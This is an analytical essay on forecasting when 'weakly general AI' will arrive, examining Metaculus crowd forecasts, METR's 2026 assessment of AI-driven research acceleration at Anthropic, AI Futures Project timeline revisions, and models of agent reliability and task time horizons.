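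GPT-6 Astra, whose ARC-AGI-3 scores appeared in September, is a plausible explanation for the fall between July and October 2026. The pattern suggests that forecasters were responding to general news about AI rather than to progress on one of the four tests. Between the June and October copies, the lower quartile moved only seven weeks earlier, the median almost ten months and the upper quartile 28 months. One would expect the late dates to move most if forecasters who thought AI would improve slowly had become less sure of it. The median for the stronger question also moved 27 months earlier, to November 2030.

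Users also commented more on the question page, adding about 15 comments a month from June to October, compared with about 7 a month over the previous eight months. This makes a real change of opinion more likely than a technical change in the pool. But if the search listing's July date for the newest copy were right after all, the fall would have come before Astra's scores, so Astra could not have caused it.

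### A lower quartile in the past

The lower quartile in the October copy had already passed. Assuming the same even spread as before, about 27% of the probability was on dates before 26 October. Unrevised forecasts can't be the main reason, because the lower quartile in June was 11 November 2026 and would have stayed there if nobody had changed their forecasts. It moved earlier, so people must have entered forecasts with more probability on early dates, or forecasts with later dates must have dropped out. The recency weighting also gives old forecasts little influence.

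The shape of the curves probably explains part of the 27%. Metaculus's entry tool builds a forecast from up to five logistic curves, which are bell-shaped with tails on both sides. On an evenly spaced date axis, someone who uses a single curve with a median 12 months away and quartiles 6 months either side of it puts a 10% probability on dates already past, perhaps without meaning to.

The rest could reflect a considered view that a public system already qualifies. The page doesn't show the split, but it has a large effect on the forecast. A forecaster who accepts the crowd's curve but is certain that no existing system qualifies should discard the whole 27%, which moves the median from September 2027 to about November 2028.

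### The crowd's record on AI questions

The crowd has forecast AI questions less accurately than questions overall. *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information* compares Brier scores, which are the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The community prediction scored 0.127 on all yes-or-no questions but 0.210 on those about AI.

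For comparison, a well-calibrated forecaster who always gave probabilities of either 30% or 70% would score 0.21, and one who always gave either 15% or 85% would score about 0.127. The crowd's forecasts on AI have been only somewhat informative. It did better on AI questions whose answer was a number or date, with an error of 0.096 on a roughly comparable scale, against 0.172 for a simple baseline. Forecasts can be scored only after their questions resolve, so this record is weak evidence about forecasts many years ahead.

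The large moves since 2020 are another reason for caution. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found that the crowd was less accurate on questions where its forecast had moved more, with a correlation of about 0.26. The correlation is modest and may be partly due to hard questions producing both more movement and more error.

The latest fall in the crowd's estimate gives little reason to forecast an even earlier date. If crowds updated too slowly, each change would tend to be followed by another in the same direction. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* tested this and found a correlation between successive changes of roughly 0.1 on the largest questions, which is too weak to be much use.

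Listening only to the best forecasters doesn't seem to help much either. For each question, *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* pooled only the forecasts of the 5 to 30 users with the best past records. These groups never clearly beat the full crowd, and on questions with more than 200 forecasters they did worse on average than everyone else combined. But the test covered only yes-or-no questions, and its author suspected that the results could differ for continuous ones.

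In early 2023, the crowd's median estimate was January 2026. That date has passed, so the forecast was too early unless the panel eventually decides that a system from before then qualified. One early median isn't much evidence of bias, because events should come after a well-calibrated forecaster's median half the time.

### The "key factors" list

The question page also has a list of "key factors", on which users vote. Each factor has a label for its impact, "earlier" or "later", and a "strength" given as a number of votes. On 30 October 2025, Anthony's page showed these five at the top:

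| Factor | Impact label | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| China starts a war with Taiwan before weakly general AI | Earlier | 27 |
| An AI becomes a student at an arts university in Vienna | Later | 22 |
| More reliable agent chains of over 50 steps, with published tests | Later | 1 |
| Fewer grid and permit delays and fewer export controls on memory and chips | Later | 0 |
| More multi-year contracts for computing and data-centre space | Later | 0 |

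The Vienna entry is almost certainly a joke about Adolf Hitler, whom the city's Academy of Fine Arts twice rejected. It has 22 times as many votes as the entry on agent chains, which are sequences of dependent actions that an AI system takes towards a goal without human correction. The votes don't measure how much an entry would affect the date.

Three of the labels seem reversed. More reliable agents, fewer delays and more computing contracts should all speed up AI progress if they have any effect, but all three are labeled "later". The entries share a style, an arrow followed by technical shorthand, so one person may have written them all and picked the wrong label or left a default in place. Reading the arrows as movements of the date doesn't explain the labels, because the arrow for delays and export controls points down while the other two point up.

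The "earlier" on the Taiwan entry is ambiguous in a different way. The entry describes a war that starts before weakly general AI arrives, so a voter could take "earlier" to mean that the war comes first or that a war would speed up AI. Some of the 27 voters may have held neither view and just agreed that the topic is important. Even if they all meant the same thing, they were under 2% of the question's 1,700 forecasters at the time.

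Measuring an event's effect on the forecast would require a unit, such as months of delay. One way is to compare two conditional forecasts, one assuming the event happens and the other assuming it doesn't. If the median were 2030 given a war and 2027 without one, the difference would be three years. That difference would not be purely the effect of the war, because a world in which war breaks out would probably differ in other ways too.

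Metaculus lets users forecast such pairs, but both halves must be existing yes-or-no questions. Someone would first have to turn the date question into one with a deadline, such as whether weakly general AI will arrive before 2029, and then pair it with a question about whether a war will start well before that deadline.

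## What forecasts of harder milestones imply

Metaculus publishes one of the few forecasts for weakly general AI. Most other forecasts are for harder milestones, such as AI that can replace AI researchers or do office work better than most professionals. These forecasts still help estimate when weakly general AI will arrive, because a system that reaches a harder milestone can usually also pass the four tests. In November 2026, one forecasting group moved its forecast for AI that can replace AI researchers to 2027, the same year as the crowd's median for weakly general AI.

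### From a harder milestone to an easier one

If any system that reached a harder milestone could also pass the four tests, the ability to pass them would arrive no later than the milestone. Someone who gives the milestone a 50% chance by December 2027 must give that ability at least a 50% chance by then. Their median date for the milestone is therefore an upper limit on their median date for the ability to pass the tests, and the same is true of the quartiles.

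A forecast for a harder milestone sets only a latest date for weakly general AI. A person who expects the harder milestone in 2050 can consistently expect the four tests to be passed in 2026 or in 2049. Subtracting a fixed gap from the harder date doesn't reliably narrow this range, because the gap keeps changing. Metaculus's medians for general AI and weakly general AI were 68 months apart in October 2025, 56 in June 2026 and 38 in October 2026.

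The most useful harder milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, defines it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Such a system could surely pass the SAT and Winograd tests. It might fail the Turing test if the company had trained it to write terse reports and always admit to being an AI. It could also fail at *Montezuma's Revenge* by mistiming jumps, because research happens mostly in text and code.

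A specialised research system is therefore a possible exception, but probably a short-lived one. The models that AI companies now use for research are general language models that also read images and hold conversations. A system that could replace a company's researchers could also do the research needed to pass. It could practise on other games, fine-tune itself on the results and check that it could still chat. A reasonable guess is 75% that the first SAR could pass without changes, and 95% that its owner could produce a passing version within a few months if the owner wanted to.

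The company would also have to tell the public about the system, because the date depends on a public description. Companies already keep models private for months. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026 at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. A company with an SAR might wait longer, since it would want its computing power for research. If the first SAR existed in July 2027 and stayed secret until January 2028, it could not qualify before January 2028, though a weaker public system might have qualified earlier.

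That last possibility makes the forecast less sensitive to SAR than it first appears. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 50% chance by the end of 2027. She puts the chance that somebody will have publicly described a qualifying system by then at 85% if SAR arrives and 45% if it doesn't. Her overall probability is 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.45, or 65%. Lowering the chance of SAR to 20% lowers this only to 53%. In practice the 45% should fall somewhat too, because evidence against SAR arriving by then usually suggests slower AI progress in general.

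### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Much of the case for an early SAR comes from one investigation. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that measures what AI models can do, spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 at Anthropic investigating whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

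Anthropic gave METR unusual access. According to thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the report at length (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI), Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, training computation, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a few items altogether. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

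METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built the original index by combining scores from many benchmarks into one scale. The scale can compare models tested on different benchmarks, and can still measure progress after the best models have reached the highest scores on older ones. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

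Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise it. It was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

Outsiders can check only some of this. Anthropic had the right to redact the report, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also agreed with many of METR's conclusions and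 promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks. The published argument relies mostly on the index, so for now readers must take the 80% largely on trust.

The 1.9 figure is also uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. If the earlier figures were too low, part of the measured speed-up comes from the low baseline.

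The estimate also depends on which models are included. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR got a higher one by adding newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. As thezvi points out, someone who looks only at the public models can still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The evidence that the faster pace has lasted therefore comes from scores that nobody outside the company can reproduce.

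METR says the estimate could be too high because the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also says it could be too low because some growth rates had recently risen again, and because the index has sometimes understated the real-world effects of better models. The project's staff disagreed among themselves, though most came to accept a figure of about two.

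The bias towards verifiable tasks matters less for weakly general AI than for most milestones, because three of its four tests have clear scores. A bigger problem is that the Metaculus question is about the best system from any developer. If Anthropic was partly catching up, it could double its own pace without the industry's leading model improving any faster.

Epoch AI found that progress across companies accelerated on three of four measures, including the capabilities index. The best fit was two straight lines, and the line for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, rose two to three times as steeply as the other. OpenAI released the first of these models in 2024. A new training method explains the acceleration more naturally than AI-assisted research does, since the models of the time were not much use as researchers.

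The index has not shown another acceleration of that size. The highest score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, compared with Epoch's estimates of 14 and 15 for the trend since 2024. If the pace had doubled across the industry, the gain would have been nearly 30 points a year. But these scores cover only released models, and METR's estimate rose when it added unreleased ones. The two sets of figures are compatible if Anthropic is getting faster and most of the resulting progress isn't yet public.

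### How much AI speeds up AI research

Estimates of the speed-up from AI range from 4% to twelvefold, partly because they measure different things. If coding takes 40% of an engineer's time and AI makes coding four times as fast, all the engineer's work takes 0.6 + 0.4/4, or 70%, of the time it took before, so the engineer is only 1.43 times as fast overall. The company's progress speeds up even less, because its researchers must wait for experiments to run on a limited supply of chips.

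| Estimate | What it measures | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| METR's study of developers, February 2026 | Work speed with AI tools | 1.04 to 1.2 |
| *My picture of the present in AI*, early 2026 | Research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic | about 1.6 |
| Anthropic's staff survey, April 2026 | Self-reported gain | 4 |
| Anthropic's Slack polls, October 2026 | Self-reported gain with the newest internal model | about 12 |
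| The AI Futures Project's reading of METR's report | AI's effect on Anthropic's overall pace | 1.7 |

METR thinks its own study underestimated the speed-up from AI, because developers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the speed-up in research engineering at 1.4x at the start of 2026 and 1.6x a few months later.

The staff polls probably overstate productivity gains by a lot. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered them very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and an individual's gain isn't the same as the company's. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its sample size and the way it framed its questions. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety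 research group, explains that a fourfold gain would mean Anthropic would be just as happy to have no AI tools and staff who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood considers that very unlikely.

Code output is a less subjective measure, though it needs a lot of interpretation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if each line were as good and as concise as before, a researcher's total output would have more than doubled under standard economic models. Some of his colleagues disagree. The assumption about quality is doubtful, because people tend to write more code for the same result when code becomes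 easier to produce.

None of this amounts to AI doing the research by itself. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of its AI research and development work Claude was "leading", and the share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August 2026. But the staff told METR that the gains came mainly from assistance. An SAR would have to make the most important contributions to model training on its own, and McCandlish said in his statement that METR had found AI can't yet do this.

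METR saw no clear sign that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would stop further progress within 12 months. It was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic shared more detail. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for such risks by mid-July. METR also said that the company's public risk report understated the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

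### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times in 2026. In April its model relied on METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task can be, in the time a skilled human would need, for an AI to complete it at a given success rate. The group estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. It was hard to know how far to extrapolate, because nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's engineers.

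In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other measures, company revenue and coding uplift. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The milestone they forecast was the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would find harder to give up than all its human software engineers. The three measures gave similar dates, and the overall forecasts were only slightly earlier than before. The authors still differed widely, especially about how late the milestone could be:

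| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These are conditional forecasts, which assume that companies go as fast as they technically can.

#### An extrapolation by hand

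The group's simplest method extrapolates the uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. The calculation requires three numbers and a logarithm. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months for the uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder.

1. The gain in August was 2 − 1 = 1, and an Automated Coder needs 20 − 1 = 19, so the gain has to grow 19-fold.
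2. Since 2 to the power 4.25 is about 19, this takes 4.25 doublings.
3. At 5 months each, 4.25 doublings take about 21 months, which leads to May 2028.

The doubling time comes mostly from Anthropic's surveys, in which the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain above 1 therefore rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling every two months. The authors lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos was above the long-term trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it to 5 months out of respect for more cautious colleagues.

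If employees always report twice the true gain in the surveys, the estimated doubling time is still correct. Correcting the exaggeration lowers the starting point by one doubling, which delays the forecast date by only 5 months. Exaggeration that grows over time, perhaps because staff become more enthusiastic with each model, is a more serious problem because it would make the doubling time look too short.

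| Change to Kokotajlo's numbers | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 10 months | early 2030 |
| Uplift in August of 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift in August of 1.04 | spring 2030 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The definition of an Automated Coder is vague, but the exact level required hardly matters here. Most of the uncertainty is about AI's current effects, since people who study the same companies disagree about whether it makes engineers 4% faster or four times as fast.

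#### The November revision

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected an SAR in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed AI development by much. In August, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had given an SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors said METR's report was the biggest single reason for the change.

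From that report they inferred that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Simple arithmetic gives about the same figure: a pace of 1.9 is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. In August, the earliest of the group's model-based forecasts had given a speed-up that large by November a chance of less than 4%. They then estimated the date of an SAR in several ways:

| Method | SAR arrives |
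|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does at each level of autonomy | late 2027 |
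| Growth in self-reported uplift | mid-2028 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks. They mostly use data from one company, and several rely on METR's estimate or Anthropic's staff surveys, so one mistake could shift most of the dates together. For the same reason, a forecaster shouldn't count METR's report and the AI Futures Project's revision as independent evidence.

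The February 2027 date deserves the least weight. The full model simulates many possible futures, and this date comes from only those that matched the present. The model gave the present such a small chance that the few matching runs may match for the wrong reasons. Requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026 gave later dates, and the authors call their analysis of what went wrong with the model highly preliminary.

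The measurement could also be wrong, given how unlikely the result seemed in August. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 implies a speed-up from AI of 1.24 to 2.6, and the figure of 1.4 for all developers implies about 1.3. A speed-up of about 1.3 would have surprised few people, since Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose estimates the group often uses, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to thezvi.

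The November update also gives a 35–65% chance, depending on the author, that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. This milestone is more useful than SAR in one respect, because a system that excelled at research but was very poor at conversation would not meet it. Anyone who accepts those numbers should think it at least as likely that AI will be able to pass the four tests by then. The crowd's October median predates both METR's report and this update, so the next median may be an earlier date.

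### Slower forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, got much later dates. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the forecasters with the best records.

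Because of that assumption, the forecasts imply less than a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. Combining the two medians gives roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, though the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. The definition also makes the date later, because AI falling short in a single occupation, such as one that depends on personal trust, would be enough to postpone it.

Weakly general AI could arrive next month even if these experts are all right, since it doesn't have to outperform a good lawyer. Their forecasts set an upper limit on the date, but a 40% chance by 2050 is too loose a limit to help choose between 2027 and 2030. The experts' dates may also be too late. The institute itself says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. It ran the survey in April and May 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and METR's report,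 and doesn't seem to have published a newer one.

Forecasts of other demanding milestones fall in between. One forecast, which readers debated on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 25% chance that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027. The chance that AI passes the four tests by then could still be much higher.

The technology writer Ramez Naam made a more direct objection in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September 2026. If AI were making AI research much faster, its performance on real research work should be rising, but he interpreted OpenAI's results on such tasks as showing no improvement. METR's report, published two months later, seems to counter his objection because it found a faster pace inside a company, but it measured well-specified tasks. An SAR needs to be good both at solving problems with a known answer and at deciding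 which problem to work on. Naam and METR would both be right if models were improving quickly at the first but remained poor at the second.

Second Thoughts, a blog on AI progress, carries a similar dispute about *AI 2027*. A critic noted that, by the scenario authors' own estimate, the speed-up from AI had reached only 17% of what they had predicted for that point. Their overall score of 65% came mainly from benchmarks and data-centre construction, which are poor measures of real-world ability. The reply was that the revenue of the leading AI companies had since exceeded the prediction, and customers presumably pay for something that works.

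Revenue is good evidence that the models are useful, but the growth rate of combined revenue can rise even if no single company's does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so Anthropic's rising share of the total was enough to move the combined rate towards tenfold.

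Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that large language models fail unpredictably when a situation differs from their training data. In September 2026 he disputed claims that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, and ARC Prize wasn't claiming it was. Astra's success at unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 weakens Marcus's argument, but unpredictable failures would still be a good reason not to let AI run a research programme unsupervised.

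They would matter less for the four tests, which all allow some mistakes. Neither Marcus nor Naam appears to have revised his view since METR's report. If they are right about research, there will be no SAR to work out how to beat the game, and a pass will depend on ordinary improvements in vision and timing, or on somebody building better software around an existing model.

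## Reliable long chains of agent actions

A language model that plays *Montezuma's Revenge* has to look at the screen, choose a move, see what happened and choose again, thousands of times, with nobody to correct it. One of the key factors Metaculus lists concerns agent chains of more than 50 steps. Long chains are hard to complete reliably because a single bad step can spoil everything after it. But some models could already complete hundreds of simple steps in 2025, and a player who dies in the game can start again.

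### How errors compound

If an agent must take n steps, succeeds at each with probability p regardless of the others, and can't recover from a failure, it finishes with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59.9% | 7.7% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 81.9% |

To finish 50 steps 90% of the time, the agent would have to succeed at each step 99.79% of the time, which allows about one failure in 475 steps.

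If an agent completes each step with probability p, the longest chain it can finish with probability s is ln s / ln p steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to explain why progress can look slower than it is. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a test of single steps, but it lengthens the chain the agent can finish half the time from 69 steps to 693.

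### Checks, retries and repeated mistakes

The formula assumes that an agent never fixes a mistake. If an agent fails at 1% of steps but notices nine in ten of its failures and can redo those steps, only about 0.1% of steps remain uncorrected. Its chance of finishing 50 steps rises from 60.5% to about 95%, as it would if the agent made a tenth as many errors.

Retrying a step works only if the agent can undo it, and an agent can't take back an email it has sent. Retrying also helps much less if the agent failed because it misunderstood something, since it will probably fail the same way again.

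Mistakes can cause further mistakes. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to five-letter words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller open models they tested, was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would still have been 86% after 15 turns.

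The researchers then replaced some of the models' earlier answers in the conversation record with wrong ones. The more wrong answers the record contained, the worse the models did on turn 100. Even very large models, which were nearly perfect when the record was correct, got worse as the researchers added errors. The likely reason is that training teaches a language model to continue a text in the most probable way, and a record full of errors probably continues with another error.

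Models that reason before answering didn't have this problem. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 did just as well on turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. For models that don't reason, deleting the earlier turns also helped, but telling them to check their own answers only partly fixed the problem. So someone building software for the Atari game should probably give the model a short summary of where it is and what it has tried, instead of the full log of its mistakes.

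### METR's time horizons

Most real tasks don't divide into equal steps, which is one reason to measure them in human time, as METR's time horizons do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.
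2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR checks the runs for cheating, then fits an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

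The longest horizons have grown from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. These are some of the values published since late 2025:

| Model | Date of METR's result | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | late 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | upper end above 20 hours |
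| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | about 16 hours or more | beyond the reliable range |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week | – |

The intervals are wide because METR had few very long tasks, and the best models solved some of the hardest ones. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported new results from a set that includes much longer tasks. The figure for Astra comes from that update, but it is third-hand. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) took it from the news site The Information.

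#### Forecasting the horizon

METR first estimated, in March 2025, that the 50% horizon doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the revised data of January 2026, puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Faisal gives a November figure of 3.6 months.

If the horizon was 40 hours when Astra came out in September 2026 and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about 400 hours in September 2027, the month of the crowd's median forecast for weakly general AI. With the old seven-month doubling time, it would be about 130 hours.

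Forecasts of the horizon have recently been too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra gave a median of 24 hours for the end of the year and a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Seven weeks later, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought her forecasts for software had been much too conservative. Astra's horizon of a working week is at about the top of her range, though METR measured it with a different set of tasks.

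Forecasters must also decide how long a horizon is needed. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. At his doubling time of four months, that change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months. The four tests for weakly general AI need horizons far shorter than a year, so the growth rate matters much less for this question.

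#### What the tasks leave out

METR's tasks are mostly about software, and a computer can score them automatically. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that METR's own messiness ratings for these tasks averaged only 3.2 out of 16 in the original paper, while writing a good research paper would score at least 9. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that very few of the tasks penalize mistakes. Agents that can try things freely will look more reliable over long chains of actions than they would be where mistakes have serious consequences.

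The November update added tasks that need judgement, and models did badly on them. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Work inside companies also seems harder for AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own real research tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

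Both findings are good reasons to doubt that a week-long horizon on software tasks means a week-long horizon in an office. They are weaker objections for the Atari game, which has fixed rules and lets anyone check whether the player has entered a room. A stronger objection for the game is that METR doesn't test vision and timing. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, so an agent that can program for a week may still be unable to play the game for five minutes.

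### The constant-hazard model

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complains that a graph of 50% success doesn't address reliability at all. A forecaster who wants an 80% or 99% horizon needs either more data or a theory of how success rates fall as tasks get longer. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple theory in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human, which is the pⁿ formula with minutes in place of steps.

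Under this model an agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If it has a 50% chance of completing one day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Its chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/T), where T is the 50% horizon. Setting this chance to 80% gives an 80% horizon of T × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32 T. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of T and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

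The model was fairly accurate at first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, for which the model predicted an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR estimated 15. But the model's predicted 80% horizons were mostly too long. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while the model predicted they would be about three times shorter.

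Claude Opus 4.5 fitted the model much worse, because it was far less reliable on short tasks than its 50% horizon suggested. That horizon was 289 minutes, so the model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR's figure was 27 minutes. On tasks of that length, the model predicts a failure rate of 6%, while METR's curve puts it at 20%.

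#### Explaining the gap

Some of the gap may be noise, given how uncertain the 289-minute figure is. It could also arise because agents are most likely to fail early in a task. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/λ)^κ), where λ sets the time scale. If κ is 1, the risk of failure at each moment stays constant, and if κ is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. He found κ values of 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and 0.37 for people, who rarely failed after the first few minutes.

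In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gave up the constant hazard rate because of these results. Opus 4.5 still puzzled him. Its gap of 289 to 27 would need a κ of about 0.48, closer to the human value, but Hamilton's estimate for that model was similar to those for other AI agents.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same gap without any change in the hazard during a task, as Ord noted in his first paper. For example, an agent might never fail at half of the tasks and have a half-life of 37 minutes on the others. It would then succeed on 80% of 27-minute tasks and 50% of 289-minute tasks, as Opus 4.5 does. Its hazard would be constant during each task, but the hazard for the whole set would seem to fall because nearly all its successes on long tasks would come from the easy half.

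Zhao (2026) proves a general version of this point in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. When the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, METR's curve is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. No amount of data with only one run per task could distinguish these three cases.

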